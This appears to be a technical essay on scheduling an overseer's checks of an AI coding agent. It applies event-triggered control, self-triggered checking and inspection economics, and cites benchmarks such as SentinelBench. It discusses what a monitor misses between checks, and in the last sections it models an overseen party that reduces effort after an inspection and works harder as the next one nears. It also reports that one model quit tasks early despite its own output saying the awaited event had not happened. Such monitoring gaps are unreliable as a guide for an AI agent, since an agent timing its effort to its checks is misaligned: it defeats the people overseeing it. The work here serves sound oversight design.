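Calling the language model at every frame gave the freshest possible guidance but scored lower than the gate. Some of the model's advice was evidently bad from the start, and a schedule that only limits the age of advice would not filter it out. The best fixed interval ranged from every frame to every 50 frames across the 14 types of traffic scene, except for one type in which it was best never to call the model.

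### Predicting between checks

Leap-VLA's fast network has a measure of how old its information is, but nothing in the system represents what has happened since. Control engineers often fill this gap with a model that predicts forward from the last measurement. A ship's navigator does the same with dead reckoning, using the ship's speed and heading to estimate its position between fixes.

In the simple unstable system, the correction stayed the same between checks. A predicting controller keeps adjusting it, using an estimate z of the current deviation. It sets z to the measured value at each check, then updates it by

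dz/dt = (â − K)·z

K is still the strength of the correction, and â is the controller's estimate of the growth rate a. If â is exactly right and nothing else disturbs the system, z always equals the true deviation, and any interval is stable. With a = 1 and K = 2, holding the last value allows an interval of up to 1.10. Predicting with a growth rate 20% too high or too low allows about 2.3, so even a rough model more than doubles the limit.

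Prediction helps only with the predictable part of the change. It doesn't help with the random walk that Sun and colleagues study, because the last value is already the best guess. Unpredictable disturbances also add to the error as guidance ages, no matter which model is used.

An overseer can predict what the agent will have done by the time its advice arrives, and word the advice to fit. If the log shows that the agent has just started the test suite, the tests will probably have finished when the advice arrives 10 steps later, so the overseer can say what to do if they pass and what to do if they fail. It can also ask for the agent's plan along with the log, and write its advice for the step the agent will have reached. A wrong prediction introduces a new error, so it is best to predict only the next few steps.

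### What an overseer should send

An instruction to take a single action goes out of date fastest, because it suits only the situation in which it was chosen. A goal lasts longer if the agent can work out how to reach it. *ABot-N1* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots that walk through buildings and streets. A slow model marks a point in the camera image, such as a safe spot on the pavement about 5 metres ahead, and sends both the point and the image to a fast controller. As the robot moves, the controller compares that image with its current view and keeps heading for the same spot. A command to turn left would be out of date after a few steps, but the spot remains the right place to go until the robot reaches it or something blocks the way.

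The training included simulated delays. For object-finding tasks, it also hid parts of the guidance at random so that the controller would not depend on any one part. A smaller version runs on a four-legged robot at 10 control steps a second. On outdoor routes in simulation, ABot-N1 succeeded in 92.9% of runs, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sending a goal that the robot can track.

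For a coding agent, the same idea favours goals, limits and conditions.

| Guidance | When it goes stale |
|---|---|
| Action: "Replace line 212 with this code" | When the agent adds or removes a line above it |
| Goal: "Make the parser accept empty headers" | When the parser accepts them, or the user's request changes |
| Limit: "Do not change the public interface" | Rarely during one task |
| Condition: "If the test fails twice more, undo the change" | When the agent moves on to another problem |

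Conditions in an overseer's guidance are useful because the agent applies them to the current situation, which the overseer hasn't seen. They can also make guidance lapse when it goes stale. For example, an overseer could tell the agent to ignore a piece of advice if a particular file has changed since step 30. Programmers' patch files already use this kind of condition. A patch includes a few of the lines around each change, and the tool applies the patch only if it finds those lines.

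Goals leave more decisions to the agent, so they suit an agent that can carry them out. A wrong goal may also do more damage than a wrong action, because the agent keeps finding new ways to pursue it. If the agent is about to do something irreversible, the overseer should simply tell it to stop.

A developer can estimate how quickly each kind of guidance goes stale by replaying recorded runs. The overseer reads the log up to step 100, then separately up to steps 110, 120 and 140, and the developer notes when the overseer's advice changes in substance. This measures the equivalent interval without running the agent again. Even if the advice stays the same for 100 steps, the invented agent still needs a check every 50, because it can start on a harmful course while its guidance is up to date.

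## Rules that call the overseer when a condition is met

An overseer on a fixed schedule checks as often when work is going smoothly as it does in a crisis. The gate in Ang and colleagues' driving system did better mostly because of its timing. Control engineers call checking when a condition is met, instead of at set times, *event-triggered control*. A monitor that needs few resources measures the system between checks, and a rule, the *trigger*, calls the overseer when the measurement crosses a limit. If engineers can write down the physics of a machine, they can choose a limit that guarantees the machine stays stable.

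### Comparing the present with the last check

Paulo Tabuada published the best-known trigger in 2007. Between checks, the correction in force suits the deviation that the overseer measured at the last check, and it suits the real deviation less and less as that changes. Tabuada's trigger tracks the difference:

gap = x(last check) − x(now)

The rule triggers a new check when the deviation has changed since the last check, in either direction, by a set fraction s of its present value. Suppose s is 0.4 and the deviation was 1 at the last check. If the deviation shrinks, the next check comes when it reaches 0.71, because it has then changed by 0.29, or 40% of 0.71. If a disturbance makes it grow instead, the next check comes at 1.67.

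The proof of stability is short for the simple unstable system, in which the deviation grows at rate a and the overseer orders a push of K times the measured deviation. The measured deviation equals the present one plus the gap, so

dx/dt = −(K − a)·x − K·gap

The term with x pulls the deviation towards zero, as continuous watching would. The term with the gap is the effect of old information, and at worst it pushes the deviation away from zero. Because the trigger never lets the gap exceed s times the deviation, this push is at most K·s·|x|. The pull is stronger at every moment if K − a is greater than K·s, which means

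s < (K − a) / K

The deviation then shrinks at a rate of at least K − a − K·s. Tabuada's version also covers nonlinear systems with many variables, provided the loop is input-to-state stable when the gap is treated as a disturbance. This stability condition is still unproven for coding agents.

With a = 1 and K = 2, s has to be below 0.5. If s is 0.4 and nothing disturbs the system, the deviation t time units after a check is 2 − e^t times what it was at the check, and the gap is e^t − 1 times that value. The trigger fires when

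e^t − 1 = 0.4 · (2 − e^t)

which gives t = ln(1.8/1.4), or about 0.25. A fixed schedule keeps this system stable with checks up to about 1.10 apart, so the trigger calls the overseer more than four times as often as stability requires.

Some of the extra checks improve the result, since the deviation keeps shrinking instead of swinging from side to side. But most are needed for the guarantee. The proof covers the case where the gap pushes in the worst direction, which can happen if a disturbance has made the deviation grow since the last check. Without disturbances, the gap in this system helps, because the old push is stronger than the shrinking deviation needs, so any value of s would work. Even the largest value the proof permits, just under 0.5, lengthens the interval only to 0.29.

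Without disturbances, the size of the deviation cancels out of the calculation, so the trigger fires every 0.25 time units however far the system is from its course. Postoyan, Sanfelice and Heemels, in *Inter-event Times Analysis for Planar Linear Event-triggered Controlled Systems*, find that for linear systems with two variables and small s, the times between checks stay nearly constant or converge to a constant value if the system would return to its course without oscillating under continuous feedback. Rajan and Tallapragada (2022), in *Analysis of Inter-Event Times in Linear Systems under Region-Based Self-Triggered Control*, report that the times often settle in this way, although some systems produce repeating or even chaotic patterns. An overseer therefore gains little from this kind of trigger unless something unpredictable happens, and even then it may not save checks.

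### Infinitely many checks in a finite time

The tolerance in Tabuada's rule shrinks with the deviation, but disturbances don't. Suppose the deviation is 0.01 and a steady disturbance pushes it towards and then past zero at a speed of 0.1. With s = 0.4, the trigger fires each time the deviation has shrunk by a factor of 1.4, at 0.0071, 0.0051, 0.0036 and so on. The first interval lasts about 0.026 time units and the tenth about 0.0014. The deviation would reach zero within 0.1 time units, but the trigger would have to fire infinitely many times first. Engineers call this *Zeno behaviour*, after Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise.

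Without disturbances, there is a guaranteed minimum time between checks. De Persis, Postoyan and Tesi (2022), in *Event-triggered Control From Data*, derive it from how fast the gap can grow relative to the deviation:

minimum time = (1/α) · s/(1 + s)

For the simple system, α is the larger of K − a and K. When s is 0.4, the formula guarantees at least 0.14 time units between checks, while the true interval is 0.25. But *On minimum inter-event times in event-triggered control* (2013) shows that for several popular triggers, arbitrarily small disturbances can remove any positive minimum time between checks.

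Measurement noise causes a similar problem. If readings jitter by 0.01 and the deviation is 0.02, the jitter alone looks like a gap of about half the deviation, so the trigger can fire again right after a check. Scheres, Postoyan and Heemels (2022), in *Robustifying Event-Triggered Control to Measurement Noise*, call a trigger with Zeno behaviour "practically useless" because nobody can build it and it saves nothing compared with a fixed schedule.

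A coding agent acts in separate steps, so its trigger can fire at most once per step. Suppose the trigger tracks the number of failing tests, again with s = 0.4. If 50 tests were failing at the last check, it doesn't fire until the number falls to 35. If only two are failing, and one of them passes or fails at random, the trigger fires every time that test's result changes. When this happens often enough, an overseer that handles one check at a time is never idle. For the invented agent, with a latency of 10 steps and a cost ratio of 20, the checks would use 2 agent steps per step of work, ten times as much as on the most efficient fixed schedule. The trigger would waste most of these steps when the work is nearly finished.

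### An absolute threshold or a minimum wait

One remedy is to add a constant ν to the tolerance, so that the trigger fires when the gap reaches

s·|x| + ν

However small the deviation is, the gap then has to grow to at least ν before the next check, which takes time. If disturbances in the simple system never exceed 0.1 and ν is 0.01, the formula that De Persis and colleagues give for this case guarantees at least 0.07 time units between checks. Control becomes somewhat less precise, because the trigger does not respond to small changes near the goal. The proof then guarantees only that the deviation ends up within 0.6 of zero, with 0.1 due to the threshold and 0.5 to the disturbances.

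The threshold must also be larger than any change that noise alone can produce. If each reading can be wrong by up to n, two readings of the same deviation can differ by up to 2n, so ν should be greater than 2n. Scheres and colleagues prove that such triggers can work when engineers know only an upper bound on the noise. Some earlier methods also required the noise to vary smoothly, which real sensors don't guarantee. For the coding agent, a trigger that ignores changes in a single test no longer reacts to the random test, but it may also miss a single real failure.

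The other remedy is a minimum wait after each check, during which the trigger can't fire. For the simple system with s = 0.4, De Persis and colleagues' formula allows a wait of up to 0.25 without losing the guarantee. This is the same interval that the trigger settles into when nothing disturbs the system. The advantage of a minimum wait is that the deviation can still shrink to zero if the disturbances stop.

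De Persis and colleagues compared the remedies on a simulated system with two variables and a persistent disturbance. With the absolute threshold, checks were frequent at first and became sporadic as the deviation shrank. The minimum wait required many more checks, and the trigger eventually fired almost every time the wait ended, because the tolerance near the goal was so small that the gap had usually exceeded it by then.

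If a coding agent's overseer finishes one check before starting the next, it already has a minimum wait between checks. This wait limits how often the overseer is called needlessly near the end of a task, but only a threshold stops those calls. Developers can also combine the wait with a threshold, as De Persis and colleagues do in one version of their rule.

### Triggers that look less often, remember or learn from data

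Tabuada's rule requires something to measure the deviation continuously. Engineers can instead evaluate the trigger at regular moments, which guarantees a minimum time between checks. But the gap can pass its limit between two evaluations, so the rule has to be stricter. If engineers evaluate the trigger in the simple system only every 0.1 time units, it fires at 0.3 instead of 0.25. By then the gap is 54% of the deviation, more than the 50% the proof allows. Lowering s to 0.28 makes the trigger fire at 0.2 and restores the guarantee.

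Any trigger for a coding agent is of this type, because a monitor can check the condition at most once per step. Checking less often takes less work but adds to the delay. A monitor that checks the hypothetical agent every 10 steps can miss a mistake for up to 10 steps, and the overseer's correction then takes another 10 steps to arrive.

Girard (2013), in *Dynamic Triggering Mechanisms for Event-Triggered Control*, gives the trigger a memory that works like a savings account. While the gap is smaller than the rule allows, the unused allowance builds up in the account. When the gap is larger, the excess comes out, and the trigger fires only when the account is empty. For the simple system with s = 0.4, one suitable rule for the balance η is

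dη/dt = −λ·η + 0.64·x² − 4·gap²

Here λ is the rate at which the balance decays. The other two terms cancel when the gap is 40% of the deviation, which is when Tabuada's trigger would fire. With λ = 0.36 and a starting balance of zero, the next check comes after about 0.43 time units instead of 0.25. The system is still stable because the sum of x² and the balance always falls, so the gap only has to stay within its allowance on average.

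Girard proves that, from any given state, a rule with a memory never calls the next check earlier than the same rule without one. This doesn't prove that the total number of checks is lower, because by the second check the two versions of the system are in different states and the comparison no longer applies.

A trigger with a memory suits errors whose harm builds up gradually. It would let a coding agent make a brief detour after a long stretch of good work without a call to the overseer. Triggers for irreversible actions should ignore the balance, because 200 careful steps don't make it any safer to delete a database at the next one.

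De Persis and colleagues show how to design a trigger without a model of the system. In their example, they apply random inputs to the system, record its state ten times, and use the recording to calculate the correction and a safe value of s. Their method has the same requirements as Wildhagen and colleagues' method for finding the maximum interval from logs, including a known bound on any disturbances, so it doesn't apply to a coding agent either.

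| Largest disturbance | Largest s found | Guaranteed minimum time between checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.0135 |
| 0.5 | 0.0058 | 0.0004 |

The rows with disturbances use the absolute threshold with ν = 0.01. In simulation, the shortest times between checks were 0.137, 0.018 and 0.002. The guaranteed minimums were all shorter than these, the last by a factor of about five. A trigger with a guarantee may have to fire more often when the engineer knows less about the system.

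### Choosing the next check in advance

All of these triggers need something to keep measuring between checks. Anta and Tabuada (2010), in *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control*, point out that this can require dedicated hardware, because a processor that keeps testing the condition may have little time left for other work. In *self-triggered checking*, the overseer instead uses what it learns at each check to predict when an event trigger would fire, and schedules the next check no later than that. In the simple system, it would calculate the 0.25 time units in advance and measure nothing in the meantime.

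The calculation is more useful when the safe time varies. In a linear system, the safe time depends only on the direction of the deviation, meaning the proportions between the variables, and not on its size. Anta and Tabuada describe how the safe time changes with size in certain nonlinear systems. If every force grows with the cube of the deviation, doubling the deviation cuts the safe time to a quarter. The overseer can then check often while the system is far off course and less often as it returns. Anta and Tabuada also show how to calculate the safe time for different directions, and in their two examples the checks came at nearly the same times as with an event trigger.

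A simpler version is a lookup table. Rajan and Tallapragada study rules that divide the possible states into a finite number of regions and assign each a waiting time. At each check, the overseer finds which region the system is in and waits the listed time before checking again. If the system keeps returning to the same region, the checks follow a fixed schedule.

An overseer of a coding agent could use a table like this, with regions such as reading code, editing code and changing deployment settings. For the invented agent, no entry could exceed 50 steps, the longest interval that still prevents irreversible harm. The square-root rule gives a shorter interval only where the agent is more than four times as likely as usual to go wrong. If it were ten times as likely to go wrong while changing deployment settings, the entry for that work would be about 32 steps.

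The overseer can safely set a later check only if the escape time is longer than usual. It could lengthen the escape time by giving the agent read-only access and no internet connection until the next check. The forecast that nothing irreversible will happen is then much more reliable, because it no longer depends on what the agent decides to do.

Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes SentinelStep, a system introduced in October 2025 that lets an AI agent wait for an event, such as an email reply or a price drop. The system sets its own checking times, estimating a suitable interval from the task and adjusting it based on what it observes. For example, it checks an inbox more often than quarterly earnings. After each check, a coordinating model determines whether the condition has been met. If not, it schedules the next check and resets the agent to a saved state, so that the log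 of a long wait doesn't fill the agent's context.

In Microsoft's first tests, SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks. It made little difference on tasks of a minute or less. The tests don't show how much of the gain came from better timing, because the version without SentinelStep also lacked the resets. The percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes in 18 attempts, so the sample was probably small.

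### Who watches between checks?

Anyone who replaces a fixed schedule with a trigger has to decide what will watch the agent while the overseer is not looking.

| Rule | What has to run between checks | What the overseer can miss until the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Nothing | Any change |
| Self-triggered checking | Nothing | Any change that the forecast left out |
| Event trigger | A cheap watcher that is always on | Any change that the watcher can't measure |

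An event trigger needs a watcher that adds much less overhead than the overseer. For the invented agent, the fixed schedule with the least overhead adds 0.4 agent steps per step, before latency. A watcher that reads every step and adds 0.4 agent steps each time would match that overhead even if it never called the overseer. A small program that counts deleted files adds almost no overhead, while a language model that reads every action could easily add too much. The lightweight detectors in OpenAI's monitoring system are an example of the same principle.

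Self-triggered checking needs no watcher, but if a disturbance strikes just after a check, the overseer learns of it only at the next one. Self-triggering can still be the better choice if many systems share an overseer. In *Event-triggered and self-triggered stabilization of distributed networked control systems*, Postoyan, Tabuada and colleagues (2011) consider sensors and motors spread over a network with one coordinator. An event trigger would require constant reports to the coordinator, which would use up the network capacity the trigger was meant to save. With self-triggering, the coordinator needs only the last data it received, and the time of each transmission is known in advance. An overseer of many agents could similarly schedule its checks so that they don't all fall at the same moment.

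*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 100 tasks in simulated web applications. A model had to wait for an event, such as a new message or a change in a share price, and then respond. Like an overseer, it faced the choice of when to look, though it was watching a web page rather than another agent. In one version, the model had a *sleep* tool, which paused it for a time it chose. In the other, it had a *wait_for* tool, which ran a small program that compared the page's text once a second with a copy from the start of the wait. The program called a language model only when it found a new change, to check whether that change was the event.

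The program's comparison resembles the gap in Tabuada's rule, but with no tolerance, since any new change in the text could lead to a call. The program also limited how often the page could cause calls, which acted as a minimum wait. The model set a maximum time, after which the tool returned even if nothing had happened. The results below are for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested.

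| | wait_for | sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Success, tasks up to 10 minutes | 75% | 68% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median reaction time | 52 s | 42 s |
| Success, tasks up to 40 minutes | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 55 s | 39 s |

With the sleep tool, the models often paused for only 5 to 10 seconds, or not at all, so they checked far more often than necessary. GPT-5.4 also stopped some tasks before the event happened, even when its own output stated that the event hadn't happened yet. These results show that a lightweight watcher works better than a poor forecast of when to check. They are weaker evidence against self-triggering in general, because the benchmark placed the events at random times that no model could have predicted. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial timing would disadvantage a system that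 learns how often different parts of a page change.

All three models did better with sleep than with wait_for on the 42 tasks where the model had to act to find or deal with the event, for example by opening each conversation to look for an attachment. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 60% of these tasks with sleep and 50% with wait_for. A likely reason is that the watcher could compare only the text on the current page, so an event behind an unopened message might not change that text. Similarly, a watcher that reads a coding agent's commands can miss what a script does after the agent starts it.

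Both approaches have more trouble with brief events. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner and colleagues, doesn't yet include tasks that require immediate action, such as buying a share during a short dip in its price. A model that slept through the dip would find a normal price when it woke up. The program would probably notice the dip, but GPT-5.4 typically took about 50 seconds to respond after an event, and by then the price might have recovered.

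For the hypothetical coding agent, a watcher has up to 50 steps to detect a harmful course of action. If the watcher can't detect that kind of harm, the trigger never fires and the agent continues uncorrected. The overseer should therefore also check whenever 50 steps have passed since the last check, much as the wait_for tool returns when it times out. A developer can drop this rule only if the watcher reliably detects every course of action that could lead to irreversible harm.

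## When a trigger does better than a fixed schedule

A trigger saves checks only if it times them better than a fixed schedule would. A fair comparison gives both the same average number of checks and measures the error each leaves. Gleizer and Mazo (2021) point out in *Computing the sampling performance of event-triggered control* that most of the evidence for triggers comes from simulations of particular systems. Exact answers exist for a few simple systems, but they depend on whether the error comes from chance, from an opponent who picks the worst possible disturbance, or from an overseen party that adapts its effort to the timing of the checks.

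### One quantity that drifts at random

Triggers do best when a single quantity drifts randomly. *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) compares checking at fixed times, which it calls Riemann sampling, with checking when the quantity crosses a threshold, which it calls Lebesgue sampling. The trigger had a third of the fixed schedule's error.

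A coin-tossing version needs only school algebra. Suppose the deviation x goes up or down by 1 at every step, with equal chances, and each check instantly resets it to zero. The error is the average of x², which is the variance. After one step, x² has become either (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², and the average of these is x² + 1. The expected squared deviation therefore rises by 1 per step. With a check every h steps it runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on up to h − 1, so its average is

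fixed schedule: (h − 1)/2

Now let a trigger call the overseer when the deviation reaches D in either direction. The squared deviation still rises by 1 per step on average and has to reach D², so the average interval is D² steps. The average error takes one more line, using the fourth power. The average of (x + 1)⁴ and (x − 1)⁴ is x⁴ + 6x² + 1. Between two checks the fourth power rises from 0 to D⁴, so if S is the expected sum of x² over that interval,

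D⁴ = 6·S + D²

Solving for S and dividing by the D² steps of the average interval gives

trigger: (D² − 1)/6

When both methods check equally often, h equals D², and the trigger's error is exactly one third of the fixed schedule's.

With a threshold of 10, the trigger calls the overseer every 100 steps on average and leaves an error of 16.5. A fixed schedule with a check every 100 steps leaves an error of 49.5, and matching the trigger would take a check every 34 steps. On the 100-step schedule, about 38% of checks happen when the deviation is 4 or less and there is little to correct, and 27% happen after it has already passed 10.

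Latency reduces the trigger's advantage. If every correction arrives L steps after the check starts, the deviation keeps drifting during the delay, which adds L to both errors. With an average interval of 100 steps and the invented coding agent's latency of 10, the error is about 27 for the trigger and 60 for the fixed schedule, so the trigger's error is 44% of the fixed schedule's, compared with 33% without latency. A minimum wait between checks also restricts the trigger, but *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* finds that triggers with such a wait can still do better than a fixed schedule. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) reports an advantage for triggers in a class of systems with two linked variables.

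The invented agent doesn't drift like this, because it is either on course or off. A perfect watcher that added no overhead would call the overseer only when the agent went wrong, about once in 1,000 steps. Checks and mistakes would then use about 0.06 agent steps for every step the agent takes, compared with 0.44 under the best fixed schedule. No real watcher is that good, so this difference is the most a trigger could save.

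### Many quantities that drift at once

An agent can go wrong in several ways at the same time, and a check usually covers all of them. Suppose n quantities drift independently, each check resets them all, and the trigger fires when the sum of their squares reaches a limit. Meister and Allgöwer (2023), in *Performance implications of different p-norms in level-triggered sampling*, give the ratio of the errors at equal average checking rates:

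trigger's error / fixed schedule's error = n / (n + 2)

The derivation follows the same steps as before. In continuous time, the sum of squares rises on average by n per unit of time, so a trigger that fires when the sum reaches R² has an average interval of R²/n. The square of the sum rises at an average rate of 2(n + 2) times the sum, which makes the trigger's average error n·R²/(2(n + 2)). A fixed schedule with the same average interval has an average error of n/2 times R²/n, or R²/2.

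| Independent quantities | Trigger's error as a share of the fixed schedule's | Standard deviation of the trigger's interval (average 100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 82 steps |
| 10 | 83% | 41 steps |
| 100 | 98% | 14 steps |

The last column, which follows from the same kind of calculation, shows why the trigger's advantage shrinks. With one quantity, the time it takes to drift too far varies enormously, and a trigger can wait when drift is slow. With 100 quantities, some drift a long way while others stay near zero, so the sum of their squares grows at a nearly steady rate and the trigger fires at nearly equal intervals. A more sophisticated trigger wouldn't help, because the sum of squares is already the best possible measure for this problem. With 100 independent quantities, a watcher is worth running only if it uses almost no resources.

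Only the number of *independent* quantities matters. If a misunderstood bug report makes a coding agent edit the wrong files, break tests and overrun its budget, those three signs occur together and count roughly as one. An agent with many measurements may therefore still be near the favourable end of the table, though nobody seems to have measured where real agents fall.

The calculation also assumes that one check covers everything. An overseer of ten separate agents could instead read only the log of the agent that raised the alarm. Each agent can then be treated as a separate problem with one quantity, and the trigger keeps its full advantage however many agents there are, provided that reading one log takes a tenth as much effort as reading ten. If reading all ten took no more effort than reading one, regular checks of the whole group would be better, because individual alarms would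 leave more than three times as much error for the same number of checks.

### Separate alarms on each component

A simpler trigger has a separate alarm for each quantity and calls the overseer as soon as any one of them goes off. Meister and Allgöwer prove that, with enough quantities, separate alarms do worse than a fixed schedule with the same average number of checks. This refutes an earlier paper's conjecture, based on simulations, that separate alarms work as well as adding up the squares. In Meister and Allgöwer's own simulations, with 20,000 runs per setting, the fixed schedule began to do better than separate alarms at about 40 quantities. At about 70, it also began to do better than a compromise rule that adds up the deviations but gives the largest ones extra weight.

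Suppose each alarm goes off at a deviation of 1. If one quantity reaches 1 while two others are at zero, the overseer is alerted, although the sum of squares is only 1. If all three are at 0.9, the sum is 2.43 but no alarm goes off. With many quantities, the time of the first alarm is almost unrelated to how far a typical quantity has drifted. The checks then become irregular without being better timed, and irregularity alone does harm here for the same reason that equal spacing was best under the square-root rule.

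*Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same effect in groups of agents that try to stay in agreement, as vehicles in a convoy try to keep the same speed. Each agent drifts at random and watches only its own deviation since the last reset. When that deviation reaches a threshold, the agent sends a message and the whole group returns to a common value. The error is the sum of the squared differences between agents that can communicate. Beyond a certain number of agents, a fixed schedule leaves less error than a trigger. Changing the threshold doesn't alter this, because doubling it makes the average interval between resets four times as long and multiplies the errors of both methods by four.

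The separate alarms cause this effect, not the difficulty of cooperating, since it also appears in Meister and Allgöwer's study, where the quantities have no common goal. The penalty is also modest. By the limiting formulas that Meister, Aurzada and colleagues derive, a group of 1,000 agents would have about 3% more error with alarms than with a fixed schedule. So in large groups, the stronger argument for a fixed schedule is that it needs no watchers.

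Triggers can also do worse than a fixed schedule when agents share a channel. *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus* (Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer, 2022) found this under heavy use of a common network, with both methods at the same average rate. An overseer who serves many agents is a shared channel too. Agents that take turns on a fixed schedule don't have to wait, but agents that raise alarms at random times may. If each check takes 10 steps, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 5 steps when the overseer is busy half the time, and 45 steps when the overseer is busy 90% of the time.

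A developer could avoid the weakness of separate alarms for a coding agent by dividing each measurement by its usual fluctuation, squaring the results and adding them up. The division makes the number of failing tests comparable with the amount of money spent. Separate alarms are still the right choice for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

### The worst possible disturbance

Averages over random drift don't protect against a run of events that happens to suit the trigger badly. Antunes and Hespanha (2023), in *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*, therefore compare the two methods by their worst case. They measure a linear system by the smallest factor γ for which

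total squared error ≤ γ² · total squared disturbance

holds for every disturbance of finite total size. The error counts both the deviations and the effort spent on correcting them. With a fixed schedule and the best possible controller, the factor rises with the interval. In their one-variable example it is 1.41 with a check at every step, 2.02 with a check at every second step and 3.91 at every fifth.

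They prove that no trigger can beat a fixed schedule on both average checking frequency and worst-case factor. For any fixed interval of h steps, and any trigger with any controller, there is some disturbance for which the trigger either checks at least as often as the schedule, on average, or has a worst-case factor at least as large.

The proof constructs the disturbance as it would be chosen by an opponent who knows the rules of both the trigger and the controller. After each check, the opponent works out what would happen under the standard worst-case disturbance, which does the most damage for its size against a well-designed controller.

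- If the trigger would fire within h steps, the opponent applies that disturbance. The trigger has then used its next check no later than the schedule would have.
- If the trigger would stay silent for longer than h steps, the system is running uncorrected for longer than the schedule allows. The opponent adds a small extra push, too small to set off the trigger, and gains a certain minimum of extra error relative to the size of the disturbance.

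A limited number of such gains is enough to exceed the schedule's error bound, after which the opponent can let the disturbance die out. If the gains never add up to that much, only a few intervals between checks can be longer than h steps. After the last of these, the trigger checks at least as often as the schedule.

Two triggers for a system with three variables show that a trigger can lead to more checks than a fixed schedule or to a larger error. With a check every 4 steps, the best fixed schedule keeps the squared error below about 174 times the squared disturbance. The constructed disturbance made one trigger call for a check at every step, four times as often as the schedule. With the other, a simple threshold trigger, it raised the squared error to 198 times the squared disturbance.

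The theorem's main technical condition is that a sufficiently small extra push must not cause a trigger to fire when it otherwise wouldn't. Antunes and Hespanha show that a slight change to almost any trigger makes it satisfy this condition, and they suspect that a different proof could avoid the condition.

The one-third result still holds, because its disturbances were coin tosses, whereas the opponent here knows the trigger's rules. Antunes and Hespanha stress that a trigger can still achieve both a smaller error and fewer checks against a disturbance met in practice. They also cite triggers that guarantee the same worst-case factor as a fixed schedule without ever checking more often on average. Such a trigger does no worse than the schedule in the worst case and needs fewer checks when disturbances are milder. This is a good argument for triggers in systems that someone can model. For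 a coding agent, whose worst-case factor nobody can calculate, the theorem is mainly a reason not to present savings measured on ordinary tasks as a guarantee.

### When the overseen party responds to the schedule

Many people and companies under inspection adjust their effort to the timing of the checks, though they have imperfect knowledge. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied nursing homes in the United States, where inspectors arrive unannounced but on a fairly predictable cycle. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patient survival followed the same pattern.

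Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out the best timing for a regulator who inspects a firm. The firm's quality is high or low and changes at random, with effort making high quality more likely. An inspection reveals the present quality to the public, and the firm profits from a good reputation. Effort today is therefore worth something only if it still shows at the next inspection. The firm keeps working as long as, at every moment,

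average of e^(−(r + λ) · time to next inspection) ≥ q

Here λ is the rate at which the effect of past effort fades, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, and q is higher when effort is more expensive.

Suppose r + λ is 0.01 per step and q is 0.5. On a fixed schedule, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To satisfy the condition at that moment, the interval can be at most ln(2)/0.01, or about 69 steps. Just before an inspection, the incentive is then much stronger than it needs to be. If inspections instead come at random with a constant chance per step, the incentive is the same at every moment. A 1% chance per step is enough, so inspections are 100 steps apart on average. Random timing therefore keeps the firm working with 31% fewer inspections. Varas and colleagues prove that this constant chance is the optimal policy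 when incentives are all the regulator cares about.

Periodic inspections do better than random ones when the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's quality. An inspection right after another one reveals little, and one that comes very late leaves the regulator ignorant for too long. Random timing produces both. If each step has a 1% chance of inspection, about one interval in ten is shorter than 10 steps and about one in twenty is longer than 300. Periodic inspections avoid both problems and are best when the firm would work anyway.

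Where both purposes matter, the best policy is either periodic inspections or a mixture of periodic and random ones. In the mixture, the regulator waits for a period after each inspection. When the period ends, it either inspects immediately, with a certain probability, or starts inspecting at random, with a constant chance at any moment. A regulator of many firms can keep a list of those it inspected recently, leave them alone, and choose from the rest at random.

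The table below uses the invented agent's numbers to show what the choice depends on. Suppose the overseen party responds to checks as the firm above does, and also makes the agent's ordinary mistakes, which don't depend on the schedule. Each schedule gives it just enough incentive. The last two columns give roughly how many agent steps are lost to checks and mistakes combined, per step taken, before counting latency.

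| Schedule | Average interval | Total if a check costs 20 | Total if a check costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 69 steps | 0.43 | 3.02 |
| Quiet for 30 steps, then random | 95 steps | 0.59 | 2.48 |
| Random throughout | 100 steps | 0.60 | 2.40 |

A fixed schedule is better when checks take little effort, because it finds ordinary mistakes sooner. When checks take a lot of effort, the effort saved by random timing outweighs the harm from mistakes that last longer. Varas and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their regulator, showing that if information has value, inspections should be periodic below a certain cost and random above it.

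Real inspection systems partly fit this pattern. Airlines check aircraft after a set number of flight hours, mainly to find faults. Restaurant hygiene inspectors in the United States come at random, since a restaurant could easily clean its kitchen for an announced visit. Some systems also take account of the last result. From 2009, schools in the United Kingdom judged inadequate were inspected every two years, and outstanding schools every five. This makes sense in the model if information is most valuable when quality is poor.

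### What a check can see of the past

The case for random timing depends on inspections showing only present quality. But an overseer who reads a complete log can also see what happened weeks ago. If any past slacking leads to failure at the next check, and failure ends the job, an agent that has slacked gains nothing by working hard just before the check. Regular and random checks then provide incentives equally efficiently, unless slacking changes how long the job lasts.

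A trigger often does better than a fixed schedule. A researcher who slacks delays the breakthrough that would finish the project, while a safety engineer who slacks makes it more likely that a breakdown will end the project early. Suppose the breakthrough or breakdown arrives at a rate of one per unit of time, the overseer and the worker both discount the future at that same rate, and slacking forever without checks would be worth twice as much to the worker as honest work. The table shows the expected number of checks needed to keep the worker honest, with later checks discounted.

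| Task | Fixed schedule | Random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Working towards a breakthrough | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Preventing a breakdown | 2.41 | 2.00 |

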